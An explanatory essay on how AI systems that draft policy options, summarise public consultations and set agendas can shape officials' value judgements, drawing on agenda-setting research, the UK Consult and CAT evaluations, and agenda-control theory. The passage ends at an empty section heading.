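# How AI systems that frame options and set agendas affect human value judgements in government

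## What it means to leave value judgements to people

Governments use AI systems to gather evidence, estimate risks and draft options, and many laws and guidelines on the practice reserve the last step for a person. Under this principle, the *reservation rule*, AI systems may inform a decision by helping to establish what is true or what will probably happen, but only people make its *value judgements*. These are judgements about what matters and how much, such as how to weigh liberty against safety. The practice is already widespread. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an inventory in which US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and marked 445 of them as high-impact, though the total includes AI of every kind, not just systems that prepare choices for officials.

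Suppose an official is responsible for London's flood defences, and that the Thames Barrier, a row of ten movable gates, protects the city against a hundred-year flood (a worse one has a 1% chance of happening in any year). Suppose also that rising seas will reduce that protection. She asks an AI system for a brief and receives two pages with three options: keep the present barrier, build one that copes with up to 70 centimetres of sea level rise, or build a taller, more expensive one. Each option comes with a cost, an expected flood loss and a short explanation. She considers how much public money the extra safety is worth and picks the middle option. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, discusses much the same case with human scientists as the advisers. The hundred-year standard comes from his simplified example, not from the real Barrier's engineering specification,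 and the AI system and the money figures further down are also illustrative.

She made the value judgement herself, but she did not draw up the three options, choose the range of sea levels or write the paragraphs. Whether the reservation rule protects public values depends on how much those things matter.

### Facts from experts, ends from the public

The rule is older than AI. The philosopher Roussos calls its earlier form the *neutral advisor ideal* and identifies two ideas in it. The first is that moral and political values should not influence the core of science, which is gathering evidence and accepting hypotheses. The second is a division of labour, which he illustrates with a line attributed to Margaret Thatcher: "advisors advise, ministers decide."

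Max Weber, the German sociologist, is a standard source for the first idea. In Roussos's summary, Weber separated four stages at which values might enter science: choosing a problem, gathering evidence on it, accepting a hypothesis as good enough, and spreading and applying the results. On the usual reading, social and political values may properly shape the first and last stages but should stay out of the two in between. Drafting policy options is a way of applying results, so an AI system that does it is working partly outside the stages that the ideal was meant to keep neutral. In Weber's scheme, political values have a role in that work, and the only question is whose values they are.

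The democratic argument for leaving value judgements to decision-makers is that a policy decision is right when it responds to the values they represent, and they represent those values because voters chose them or because they answer to people whom voters chose. Advisers are not elected, so if their own values influence their advice, those values shape policy without a mandate, and they are unlikely to match the public's. Roussos also argues, drawing on W. E. B. Du Bois by way of the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, that the public will let science guide policy only if it trusts scientists to pursue nothing but the truth.

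*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) argues that people should keep making value judgements however good AI becomes. The paper is about research rather than government. For the sake of argument, it assumes that AI is more accurate and less biased than human researchers, and even that it understands human values perfectly. It draws an analogy with elections. Even if a system could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. On this view, people must set the standards for judging AI proposals and be able to explain why they endorse the ones they accept. They must also be genuinely free to turn a proposal down, and when they overrule the system they must do so in the open.

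That argument strongly supports leaving value judgements to people, but it gives less reason to think that people will keep making them by default. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI systems that propose research agendas, and they concede that the boundary between technical and value questions is not sharp. People can apply a standard for judging proposals only to the proposals they receive, so it doesn't help with options that an AI system leaves out.

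Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, paid more attention to what reaches the decision-maker. In a 2007 book he described four stances that a scientist can take towards a decision-maker, and Roussos retells Pielke's example of choosing a restaurant. The Pure Scientist hands over research on nutrition. The Science Arbiter answers specific questions, such as where the closest vegan restaurant is. The Issue Advocate tries to narrow the choice by arguing for one restaurant, or for Thai food. The Honest Broker of Policy Alternatives tries to widen the choice by setting out all the relevant restaurants, with information to help the diner choose, and leaves the decision to the diner.

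Pielke thinks each stance suits some situations. Answering factual questions is enough when people agree on values and uncertainty is low, and he holds that objectivity is easier when the options are already settled and only a precise technical question remains. The options in the flood brief were not already settled, since the system proposed them itself. In his view, the system should therefore act as an honest broker, which is more demanding than getting the facts right.

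Human advisers have never kept strictly to facts either. Roussos recounts a case from Sheila Jasanoff's study of US science advice. The Environmental Protection Agency had asked scientists to assess the safety of a pesticide, and they ended up weighing what would replace it and what a ban would mean for later cases. Jasanoff concluded that no one can confine scientists to technical questions. Doing without expertise is not an attractive alternative, though. Caputo describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which agencies need technical sophistication to govern complex things, but that sophistication makes their work hard for courts, legislatures and the public to oversee. He thinks AI could ease the trap by exposing hidden assumptions. An AI system is therefore not objectionable merely because it supplies more than facts.

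### The rule in law and guidance

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, contains one version of the rule. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Because of the word "solely", the article on its face does not apply when an official really makes the decision, even if she consults an AI system's output.

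The European Commission has proposed to amend the present article. EDRi (2026), a campaign group for digital rights, reads the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions and objects that the proposal would give up that prohibition. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can start only once Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The existing article stands until the two institutions agree.

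The EU's AI Act comes closer to the official's situation, because it covers systems that merely advise. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny or to miss what it leaves out. Here the article mentions in particular systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". For remote biometric identification, it also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though uses in policing,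 migration, border control and asylum may be exempt.

None of this is binding yet. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, applies Article 14 from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk because of their role in regulated products. Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

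In Britain the rule takes the form of guidance. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) tells departments to have "meaningful human control at the right stages" and to ensure that humans validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. Where people cannot review answers in real time, as with chatbots, departments have to exercise that control at other stages of development and deployment. The philosophical literature uses *meaningful human control* for a stricter standard, which requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and be traceable to a person who understands and answers for it. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* says that people, not AI systems, remain responsible for decisions.

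Of these texts, only the Playbook clearly applies to the flood brief. The GDPR article does not, because it covers decisions about individuals. The AI Act probably does not either, since a drafting tool that prepares a paper on flood defence does not obviously fit any entry in Annex III. The official complied with the Playbook, because she read the output, could have rejected it, and answers for the choice. Even if Article 14 covered her case, nothing in its list would require the system to show her which options it had left out. The legal texts keep the person's power to decide from the older division of labour, but mostly omit the honest broker's duty to widen the choice.

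*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) argues that review can turn into a rubber stamp when the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default recommendation. It is a perspective article and reports no new experiment.

### A model of the choice

Roussos uses a *decision table*, a basic tool of decision theory, to show how many parts a choice has. The rows are the options, and the columns are the relevant states of the world, each with a probability. Each cell holds the consequence of one option in one state, and the decision-maker gives it a utility, a number for how good or bad it would be. Scientists help with nearly all of this. They frame the decision, identify the possible states and estimate how likely they are, suggest options and work out consequences, but judging how good those consequences are is left to the decision-maker.

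Four letters are enough to carry this over to an AI-drafted brief:

- **A**, the *option set*: the alternatives that actually reach the decision-maker;
- **d**, the description: the wording, order and layout in which she reads them;
- **p**, the estimates: how likely the various states are and what each option would do in them;
- **w**, the value weights: how much she cares about each aim relative to the others.

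Write x_k(a) for the effect of option a on aim k. An official who followed the textbook would then choose the option in A with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ_k w_k · E_p[x_k(a)]

The formula multiplies the expected effect on each aim by that aim's weight and adds the results. Under the reservation rule, people set the weights, w, and the system may supply A, d and p.

Two terms defined earlier, from political science and psychology, correspond to parts of the model. *Agenda-setting* is influence over which problems, evidence and options people consider, and in what order, so it works mainly on A and on what p covers. A *framing effect* is a change in judgement caused by how someone describes the same facts or options, and it works through d. The formula omits d because the textbook official is indifferent to wording, so a framing effect is a departure from how that official would judge.

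The rule protects public values fully only if w does not depend on A, d and p, so that the official would bring the same weights to any brief, and only if A and p leave nothing important out. Whether her weights hold steady is a question of psychology. Whether something important is missing is a question about the brief, and she cannot settle it by reading the brief more carefully. (She must also take in the estimates as they stand. Wording that leads her to misjudge a probability can change her decision without touching what she cares about.)

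The parts are also not fully separate, even though they have different letters. In Roussos's version of the flood case, the options depend on the estimates, because planners design barriers for the sea levels that scientists have told them to expect. If the first forecast had stopped at 70 centimetres, nobody would have proposed the taller barrier. Value judgements can also enter into p, since somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough.

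No real brief meets these conditions perfectly, because every brief must be worded somehow and no list contains every option. A more useful test is whether the same official would have decided differently after reading another brief that was equally accurate and at least as complete.

### Shifts in outcome and shifts in weights

Some invented figures show how the rule can fail. Suppose the brief gives a 20% chance of a rise below 30 centimetres, a 60% chance of 30 to 70 centimetres, and a 20% chance of more than 70. With the present barrier, flood losses would be zero, £10 billion and £30 billion respectively. The 70-centimetre barrier would fail only in the highest case, with a loss of £10 billion, and the taller one would never fail.

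| Option | Building cost (£bn) | Expected flood loss (£bn) | Total if a pound of each counts the same (£bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present barrier | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Build for up to 70 cm | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Build the taller barrier | 8 | 0 | 8 |

An official who gives a pound of flood loss the same weight as a pound of spending chooses the 70-centimetre barrier. Suppose another scheme would store water upstream and move some homes, at a cost of £3 billion and with an expected loss of £2.5 billion. She would have preferred this scheme, at a total of £5.5 billion, but the brief did not include it. The omission causes a *shift in outcome*, meaning that her decision changes although her values do not. Estimates can also cause such a shift. If the brief had put the chance of the highest rise at 50% and of the middle range at 40%, the 70-centimetre barrier would have come to £9 billion in total,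 and she would have built the taller one for £8 billion.

Leaving out an aim has the same effect and is harder to spot. She may care a good deal about whether the losses fall on poor boroughs, but if the brief gives only the total for the city, her concern for fairness can't affect the decision, even though she still holds it.

A *shift in weights* is a change in how much the decision-maker cares about one aim relative to another. With every figure in the table unchanged, the taller barrier becomes the better choice once she minds a pound of flood loss more than twice as much as a pound of spending. If a vivid paragraph about flooded streets raises the weight she gives flood loss from one to three, the 70-centimetre barrier has a weighted cost of 10 (4 in spending, plus three times 2 in flood loss) against 8 for the taller one, so she builds the taller one.

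The two failures can look identical in the records. An official who was given a slanted forecast and an official whose weights were altered both sign for the taller barrier, and both can truthfully say the decision was their own. The difference appears when somebody corrects the brief. An official whose weights are intact changes her mind when she sees the missing scheme or the better forecast. If her weights have moved, even a complete set of facts may not change her mind, because she judges the facts by the new weights.

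### Value drift and legitimate change

*Value drift* happens when the values that decisions express change gradually without any accountable person choosing the change. It occurs over a series of decisions, whereas the failures above each concern a single one. Repeated shifts in weights are the most obvious cause, but repeated shifts in outcome can also produce it. If briefs on flooding left out upstream schemes for twenty years, anyone inferring the government's priorities from what it built would find a strong preference for concrete defences over moving homes or giving land back to the river, even though no official ever had that preference.

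Many changes in an official's decisions are not drift. If she learns that the sea is rising faster than she thought and chooses the taller barrier, she has changed p and kept w, so her values are the same. Advice is meant to produce this kind of change, if the new estimate is sound. A new government that says it will spend less on flood protection, and then does so, has changed w, but it has done so openly and it answers to voters. It is also not drift when an official hears from residents who would lose their homes, comes to care more about displacement, and says so in her reasons.

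So a change in w is not itself the fault. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that human values are not a fixed baseline and that the tools people use have always shaped them. If drift were defined as any influence on values, newspapers and public hearings would be at fault too.

The difficult cases lie in between. Suppose an official has read two hundred accurate summaries over three years, and each happened to open with the security risks. She now gives security more weight than she used to, and she can give reasons for her present view. It is hard to say whether she chose it. Heidari and Mohseni's requirement that people endorse what they adopt for reasons they can state is some help, but she can meet it because people are good at finding reasons for views they already hold. A stricter test would be whether she would still stand by the change after learning how it came about. That seems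 closer to what "chose" ought to mean, but she can take this test only if somebody has noticed the pattern in the summaries and told her.

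## Which problems and evidence reach the decision-maker

Before an official can compare flood barriers, someone has to bring flooding to her attention and choose what she reads about it. Researchers have studied this kind of influence, called agenda-setting, for more than fifty years. They began with newspapers and television, whose editors also choose from far more material than their audiences see.

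### From prominence to importance

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the effect in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), a study of the 1968 US presidential election. They interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, choosing undecided voters because the campaign was most likely to influence them. Each voter listed the main things the government should do something about, regardless of what politicians were saying. McCombs and Shaw also coded the campaign coverage in the newspapers, news magazines and television broadcasts that served the town, and ranked the issues by the attention each received. The voters' ranking was almost the same as the media's, with a correlation of 0.967 for the most prominent news items.

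That figure is based on only a handful of broad issues, such as foreign policy and law and order, so a near-perfect match is less remarkable than it looks. It also doesn't show which way the influence ran. Editors may have been covering what already worried their readers, or people may have been thinking about the Vietnam War regardless of the coverage.

Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder tested the direction of influence between news coverage and public concern in experiments published in 1982. Over several days, residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watched recordings of the evening news, unaware that the researchers had inserted older stories about a single problem. Some viewers saw added stories about weaknesses in US defences, and others saw stories about pollution or inflation. Everyone rated the importance of national problems before the first broadcast and after the last.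 In the first experiment, defence rose from sixth to second place out of eight problems among viewers of the defence stories. Pollution also rose among those who saw stories about it, but inflation did not, probably because viewers had already rated it near the top. Iyengar and Kinder reported more experiments of this type, with broadly the same result, in their book *News That Matters* (1987).

The same viewers also rated President Carter, overall and on his handling of particular problems. Those who had seen the defence stories relied more on their view of his defence record when they judged him overall. Iyengar and Kinder called this *priming*: people judge by the issues that the news makes prominent. If a viewer's overall rating is a weighted sum of her ratings on each issue, the stories raised the weight on defence, although nobody had argued that defence deserved it. This shift may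 be brief. The 1982 study could not show how long it lasted, because viewers completed the final questionnaire a day after the last broadcast.

Officials usually know their subject better than ordinary television viewers do, and they can ask for more information. But a voter in 1968 could compare several newspapers, while an official may have only one brief on a question and no other version to check it against for omissions. Her expertise probably helps most with familiar problems and least with evidence she has no reason to suspect exists.

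### AI in public consultations

This selection happens on a large scale in public consultations, in which a government invites comments on a policy before settling it. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The Incubator, a team inside government, built a tool called Consult to analyse the responses. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built a similar one, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). With both tools, software proposes a list of themes, officials revise the list, and large language models then mark which themes each response mentions. Officials write up the results.

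The best-known use of Consult was for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. A government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, claims that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts took 22 hours to check the results.

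The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through four campaigns. It left 4,146 of the campaign responses out of its question-by-question analysis because they did not follow its questionnaire. Its policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities one by one, while members of the public who filled in the form could mostly expect their answers to be grouped into themes.

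### Finding and merging themes

Suppose the flood official consults the public on the taller barrier and receives 10,000 responses. Ten come from rescue-boat crews, who warn that the new gates would block their route upstream. That warning could change her decision, but it is the kind of evidence that is easiest to lose because so few people mention it.

The CAT has a feature for such cases. Its models go through the responses several times in shuffled batches and list both the main themes and what its developers call "golden insights", points that few people raise but that are highly relevant to policy. This could keep the crews' warning from being missed. But a model then makes the first judgement about which rare points matter, and its political leanings could affect that choice.

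In the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the tool's developers compared its themes with lists that people had drawn up without seeing its output. The tool found 124 of the 165 human themes (about 75%), ranging from 57% to 85% across questions. This blind test covered only main themes. The evidence on golden insights comes from live consultations, where the tool's first list contained 90% of those that staff finally approved. But the staff started from that list and checked it against a random sample of responses, so they could have failed to notice what was missing.

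The limits of sampling are easy to calculate. If a fraction f of respondents make a point, the chance that a random sample of n responses includes it at least once is about

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of people make a point, a sample of 100 responses has a more than 99% chance of including it. The rescue crews are only one respondent in a thousand, so even a sample of 200, the top of the range that the department's guidance recommends for drawing up themes by hand, has only an 18% chance of including any of them. The department designed its review to meet a much easier goal, which was about 95% confidence that staff had missed no main theme.

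If the warning does make the list, it still has to survive merging. A theme called "rescue boats cannot pass" might end up inside "effects on river traffic", which could just as well refer to pleasure cruises. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, show how much depends on this step. They analysed 63 United Nations documents on AI in four ways:

| Method | What it produced |
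|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | The standard for depth, including relationships and assumptions that the texts left implicit |
| A statistical model of words that occur together | 14 rough topics, with no supporting quotations |
| A custom version of GPT-4 in a chat window, following a written protocol | 713 codes with quotations, from which the researchers built 12 themes |
| A script that sent each document to a GPT model separately | 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes, which two further passes reduced to nine |

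All four methods covered the same core subjects, such as human rights and security, though the AI models missed important context. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may miss less, but the problem of how to merge themes would remain. Turobov and Coyle had to write the rules that merged 57 themes into nine, even though the script looked fully automatic. They conclude that whoever writes such rules "decides which themes exist".

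In the Department for Transport's process, staff can also delete themes they consider unimportant for policy. This is a value judgement made by people, so it technically satisfies the reservation rule. But these people are analysts and policy staff preparing the evidence, and the minister accountable for the decision may never learn what they deleted.

Sorting answers into themes can hide what some of them contained. The Water Commission received 622 answers when it asked what would encourage investment in the sector. The second-largest theme, at 17% or roughly 105 answers, was "Other", a label for distinct or less common topics. The published list of the top five themes does not show what those answers contained.

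### Sorting and counting responses

Once officials have approved the list of themes, the models compare every response with it. They can't assign a response to a theme that isn't on the list, so themes missed earlier stay missing. The Department for Transport cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues in which language models generated themes and then sorted responses by them. Compared with human analysis of the same material, the best result was an *F1 score* of only 0.45. This score combines the share of human labels that the models found with the share of the models' labels that matched the human ones, and 1 means complete agreement.

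Sorting also introduces errors. When the Incubator for AI tested Consult on a consultation about disability benefits, reviewers checked its labels on 70,738 responses. They added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498, so by their standards Consult left out a theme about three times as often as it added a wrong one. The CAT erred in the other direction in its blind test, finding most of the labels that people had assigned but also adding many that they had not. Staff who checked its live results found that it sometimes misread whether a comment was for or against something. The department hoped to use the models' probability scores to identify doubtful labels, but the scores indicated near certainty even for labels that reviewers thought were wrong.

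Counting replies by theme hides how serious each one is. A campaign linked to the benefits consultation asked what losing Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, would do to people's lives. Suppose one person replies that money would be tighter and another that she could no longer afford to eat. If both replies are filed under "financial hardship", the count of two doesn't show that one loss is far worse.

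Counting responses also favours organised groups. Campaigns supplied 96% of the responses to the Water Commission, and AI can make mass responses even easier. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, says a British tool already uses AI to help people object to planning applications. Because people choose whether to respond, the Department for Transport's guidance advises staff to write "a dominant view" instead of exact percentages. This avoids false precision but makes it harder for readers to see how dominant the view was.

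A high count doesn't guarantee influence either, because evidence can reach a decision-maker in full and still make no difference if nobody is allowed to propose the option it supports. Public ownership of the water companies was the most common theme in the answers to several of the Commission's open questions. It appeared in 28% of the answers on how to encourage investment, and in 45% of the 146 comments from people who had chosen "other" on infrastructure security. But according to the Institute for Government, a think tank, the government had already excluded nationalisation from the review because of its high cost. Consult reported the theme prominently, but people had kept the option off the agenda before the first response arrived.

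### Choosing quotations and writing the summary

Quotations can restore some of the intensity that counting removes. With the CAT, people choose the quotations, so they have to read responses. However, they look for quotations that represent the key views, and the rescue crews' warning does not represent a widely held view.

The final summary can also hide disagreement. Canada's innovation ministry used four language models to help sort more than 64,000 responses to its October 2025 consultation on AI strategy. The ministry said its method put at least 90% of responses in the right category, but BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that it did not publish the prompts or explain how it measured success. The ministry's summary reports that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent without saying how many did so or who they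 were. More than a third of the respondents who named their industry worked in IT, technology or cybersecurity, so readers need to know whether the emphasis came mainly from that group.

The summary also matches much of what the AI minister and the prime minister had already argued for. Respondents may have agreed with them, but without counts or a breakdown by group, a reader can't tell real agreement from a selective summary.

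The ministry also collected 32 reports from members of an expert task force. Jaxson Khan, a former adviser to the ministry, read some of them and wrote on LinkedIn that the diagnosis was often remarkably consistent "but the prescriptions are not". He found tensions such as backing chosen companies versus building a broad ecosystem, and moving quickly versus taking time to build trust. These are disputes about what matters most, and summarising them only as a call for a "balanced approach" hides the value judgement that the reservation rule leaves to the minister.

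When a summary covers only one person's evidence, the decision-maker may miss a detail it leaves out, because no other respondent will repeat it. The UK Home Office tested a language model that summarised asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. Its evaluation, published in 2025, found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the department withdrew those from the trial. References let an official check a statement in the summary against what the applicant said, but they are less help with omissions because they only point to material the summary includes.

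### How human analysts compare

Human analysts leave things out too. They often draw their themes from a sample of one or two hundred responses, and with very large consultations some departments never analyse the rest, so those responses have no influence. The government estimates that consultations already take 75,000 days of staff time a year. The rescue crews might well fare better with a tool that processes all 10,000 responses than with a tired analyst who reads 200. The fair comparison is therefore with the analysis the department would actually have carried out, and an evaluation's results depend heavily on how the evaluators made that comparison.

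According to the press release on the water review, Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Those figures aren't comparable, because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other. The gap is smaller in the F1 scores in the release's notes, which are 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and each group and 0.74 between the groups.

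In the benefits evaluation, all the reviewers started from Consult's labels and corrected them. Consult scored 0.816 against a reviewer, while two reviewers scored only 0.710 against each other. This design would be expected to produce such a gap. If two editors correct the same draft and change different sentences, each version will probably be closer to the draft than to the other editor's version, even if the draft was poor. Consult's higher score therefore doesn't show that it sorts responses better than people do.

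The CAT's blind test, in which the tool scored 0.75, is better evidence because people had labelled the responses without seeing the tool's answers. On questions where several people labelled the same responses, the tool generally agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. Its developers ran the test and acknowledge that they may have tuned the tool to these datasets, but the result still suggests it can assign common themes about as well as a person.

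Much less evidence exists on finding the themes in the first place. The department found no studies in which separate human teams had drawn up themes from the same responses, so nobody can say whether missing a quarter of another team's themes is worse than normal human performance. About half of the CAT's themes matched nothing on the human lists. Some may have been real points that people overlooked, and others may have been trivial or invented, but the evaluation didn't separate them.

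Tests of the overall ranking don't show whether rare points get through either. In Scotland, staff reviewed all 2,000 responses to a consultation by hand as well as with Consult. According to the UK government's account in PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025), differences between the two had a "negligible" effect on the order of the themes. In the benefits evaluation, themes moved by only half a place on average, but the Incubator left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, reasoning that these would affect the overall interpretation less. That is sensible for finding out what most people said, but it is the wrong test for the flood official, because ten rescue crews can be right about the gates whatever the other 9,990 respondents think.

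A tool that is accurate on average could still work less well for particular groups. The Department for Transport found no evidence that the CAT sorted responses less accurately for any group it could compare. But the test used only three questions and people recruited online, including 11 aged 70 or over and seven with no formal qualifications. It also did not examine whether the tool was worse at finding themes raised by some groups. In the benefits consultation, Consult performed about equally well for people with and without a disability.

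Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reported that the CAT was systematically less accurate for specific groups. The department had written that it assessed *whether* this was so and found no evidence of it, but the article left out "whether" and so reversed the finding. Anyone who doubts the article can check it against the published evaluation. An official reading a consultation summary needs the same access to the original responses, which Consult's dashboard provides, but she also needs a reason to check them.

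## Which options are put forward

The flood official built the 70-centimetre barrier because her brief left out an upstream storage scheme that she would have preferred. That omission could have been an accident, but economists and political scientists have also studied what happens when the person drawing up the list of options wants a particular result. They found that such a person can greatly change the decision even when everyone's values stay the same.

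### A single offer

The simplest case is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) have in mind American local referendums, where a school superintendent might propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. They call the proposer the *setter* and assume that he wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps because he believes in the service. If the voters refuse, they get a fallback that the law fixes in advance, such as last year's budget.

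Suppose the flood official is deciding how much to spend, on a scale from 0 to 100. Her ideal is 50, she dislikes overspending as much as underspending, and spending stays at 20 if she turns the proposal down. Since 20 is 30 points from her ideal, she prefers anything between 20 and 80 to the status quo. A setter who wants more therefore offers just under 80, and she accepts. If m is her ideal and q is a status quo below it, the most she will accept is

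2m − q

With a status quo of 40, the limit drops to 60. If the status quo is already at or above her ideal, the setter can't get any increase. If she or anyone else may amend the proposal, somebody suggests 50 and she accepts it. Her values are the same in all these cases, so only the outcome differs between 50 and 80.

The setter gains most when the fall-back is bad. Romer and Rosenthal imagine a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for the new one, although under standard cost-benefit analysis, the old bridge's condition would not affect the best size for a new one worth building. They also warn that *zero-base budgeting*, which makes agencies justify their whole budget instead of starting from last year's, could raise spending on popular programmes, because the alternative to the agency's figure would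 be no programme.

They proposed a test in Oregon, where a school district could raise a certain amount without a vote, based on its 1916 tax level. That level should not affect present spending if voters were choosing from all possible budgets. But if school boards were acting as setters, districts with a low 1916 level should now spend more, other things being equal.

An official reading a brief has more freedom than a voter with a ballot paper, because she can send the brief back and ask about 50. But she has to know that something near 50 is feasible. A longer list doesn't guarantee her an option near 50 either. If she is offered 20, 79 and 100, she still picks 79. Henry Kissinger joked in his memoir *White House Years* (1979) that officials would offer a president nuclear war, present policy or surrender, with the option they wanted in the middle.

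Unlike Romer and Rosenthal's setter, whoever writes a brief can also describe the fall-back. If the brief puts the present defences at 10 when they are really 20, the highest acceptable offer rises from 80 to 90. A pessimistic estimate of the fall-back and a short list of options therefore reinforce each other, and an AI system that drafts the whole brief writes both the estimate and the list.

### A series of votes

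When a committee decides, the order in which it considers the options can matter as much as which options are on the list. Suppose three ministers are choosing between a flood barrier, upstream storage and moving homes.

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Barrier | Storage | Moving homes |
| Environment | Storage | Moving homes | Barrier |
| Housing | Moving homes | Barrier | Storage |

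Two of the three ministers prefer the barrier to storage, two prefer storage to moving homes, and two prefer moving homes to the barrier. This is a *majority cycle*, which means that whichever option the ministers choose, two of them would prefer another. The chair holds a vote between two options, then a vote between the winner and the remaining one.

| First vote | Winner | Option that enters last | Final result |
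|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier against storage | Barrier | Moving homes | Moving homes |
| Storage against moving homes | Storage | Barrier | Barrier |
| Moving homes against barrier | Moving homes | Storage | Storage |

The option that enters last always wins, so a chair who knows the ministers' preferences can get any result she likes. The ministers could respond by looking ahead. In the first row, the Treasury minister can see that the barrier will lose to moving homes, the option she likes least, so she votes for storage in the first vote and storage wins. But if all three ministers look ahead in this way, each option still wins under one of the three orders, so the chair only has to choose a different order.

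Richard McKelvey showed how far this can go in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976). His theorem applies when at least three people vote by majority on policies that vary in at least two ways, such as the height of a barrier and the number of homes to move. Each voter has an ideal policy, prefers whatever is closer to it, and votes honestly on every pair. There must also be no policy that can at least tie with every other one, which is the usual situation once there are two dimensions. Then, for any two policies x and y, there is a finite sequence

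x = a₀, a₁, …, aₖ = y

in which a majority prefers each policy to the one before. A setter who knows the voters' ideals and can call enough votes can lead them from any starting point to any other, even to a policy that they all like less than the one they started with.

Real committees don't move from policy to policy like this, partly because they hold few votes and members notice when they are being steered. The setter's power also doesn't depend on honest voting, which is another strong assumption. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) model voters who anticipate later proposals and a setter who cannot commit to what he will propose next. He still gets his favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial policy. The result requires a condition on preferences that they call manipulability, which holds in many settings, including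 dividing money.

Charles Plott and Michael Levine tested agenda control on people. When a real flying club had to choose a new fleet of aircraft, they designed a sequence of votes to lead it to the fleet they had in mind, and the club chose that fleet. Because a single club was weak evidence, they then ran laboratory experiments, reported in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They paid participants according to which option won, so that the researchers knew everyone's preferences. Groups voted on the same options under different agendas, with each vote eliminating some of the options, and generally ended up with the one their agenda was designed to produce. The method relied on participants knowing little about one another's preferences, which an open discussion or a straw poll can reveal.

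A single official with settled weights can't be led round a cycle, because the formula for V gives every option one total and the highest total wins in any order. But people often compare options more roughly, by asking which is better on most counts. The mathematician Kenneth May (1954) asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 of the students chose in a circle. An official who compares flood schemes two at a time on cost, safety and fairness could do the same, and her choice would then depend on which scheme she looked at last.

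### Issues kept off the table

All these models start once somebody has made a proposal. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that a group can also exercise power earlier, by confining public debate to questions that don't threaten it. They were criticising political scientists such as Robert Dahl, who judged who was powerful in a city by who won its open disputes. In one of their examples, a professor is unhappy with a university policy and resolves to attack it at a faculty meeting. At the meeting he says nothing, perhaps because he expects no support or fears that his colleagues will think him disloyal, so the minutes would show no conflict.

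Critics objected that nobody can observe a proposal that was never made. Matthew Crenson partly answered them in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing similar cities. The neighbouring Indiana steel towns of East Chicago and Gary had filthy air. East Chicago acted in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to the company's reputation for power, which discouraged people from raising the matter even when the company did very little. Two cities can differ in other ways, but the comparison shows that researchers can look for a missing option by finding a similar place where somebody proposed it.

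Excluding an option can be legitimate, as when ministers openly left public ownership out of the review of the water industry and could answer for that decision. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, the philosopher Ji (2026) worries about a less visible kind of exclusion, in which an AI system's categories determine which paths look realistic or responsible before anyone chooses. His argument is conceptual and mostly concerns people making large decisions about their own lives, but it also applies to policy briefs. If a system marks moving homes as "not politically feasible" and drops it from a brief, the official never sees that judgement, which is partly about what residents would or should accept.

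### Options added to the list

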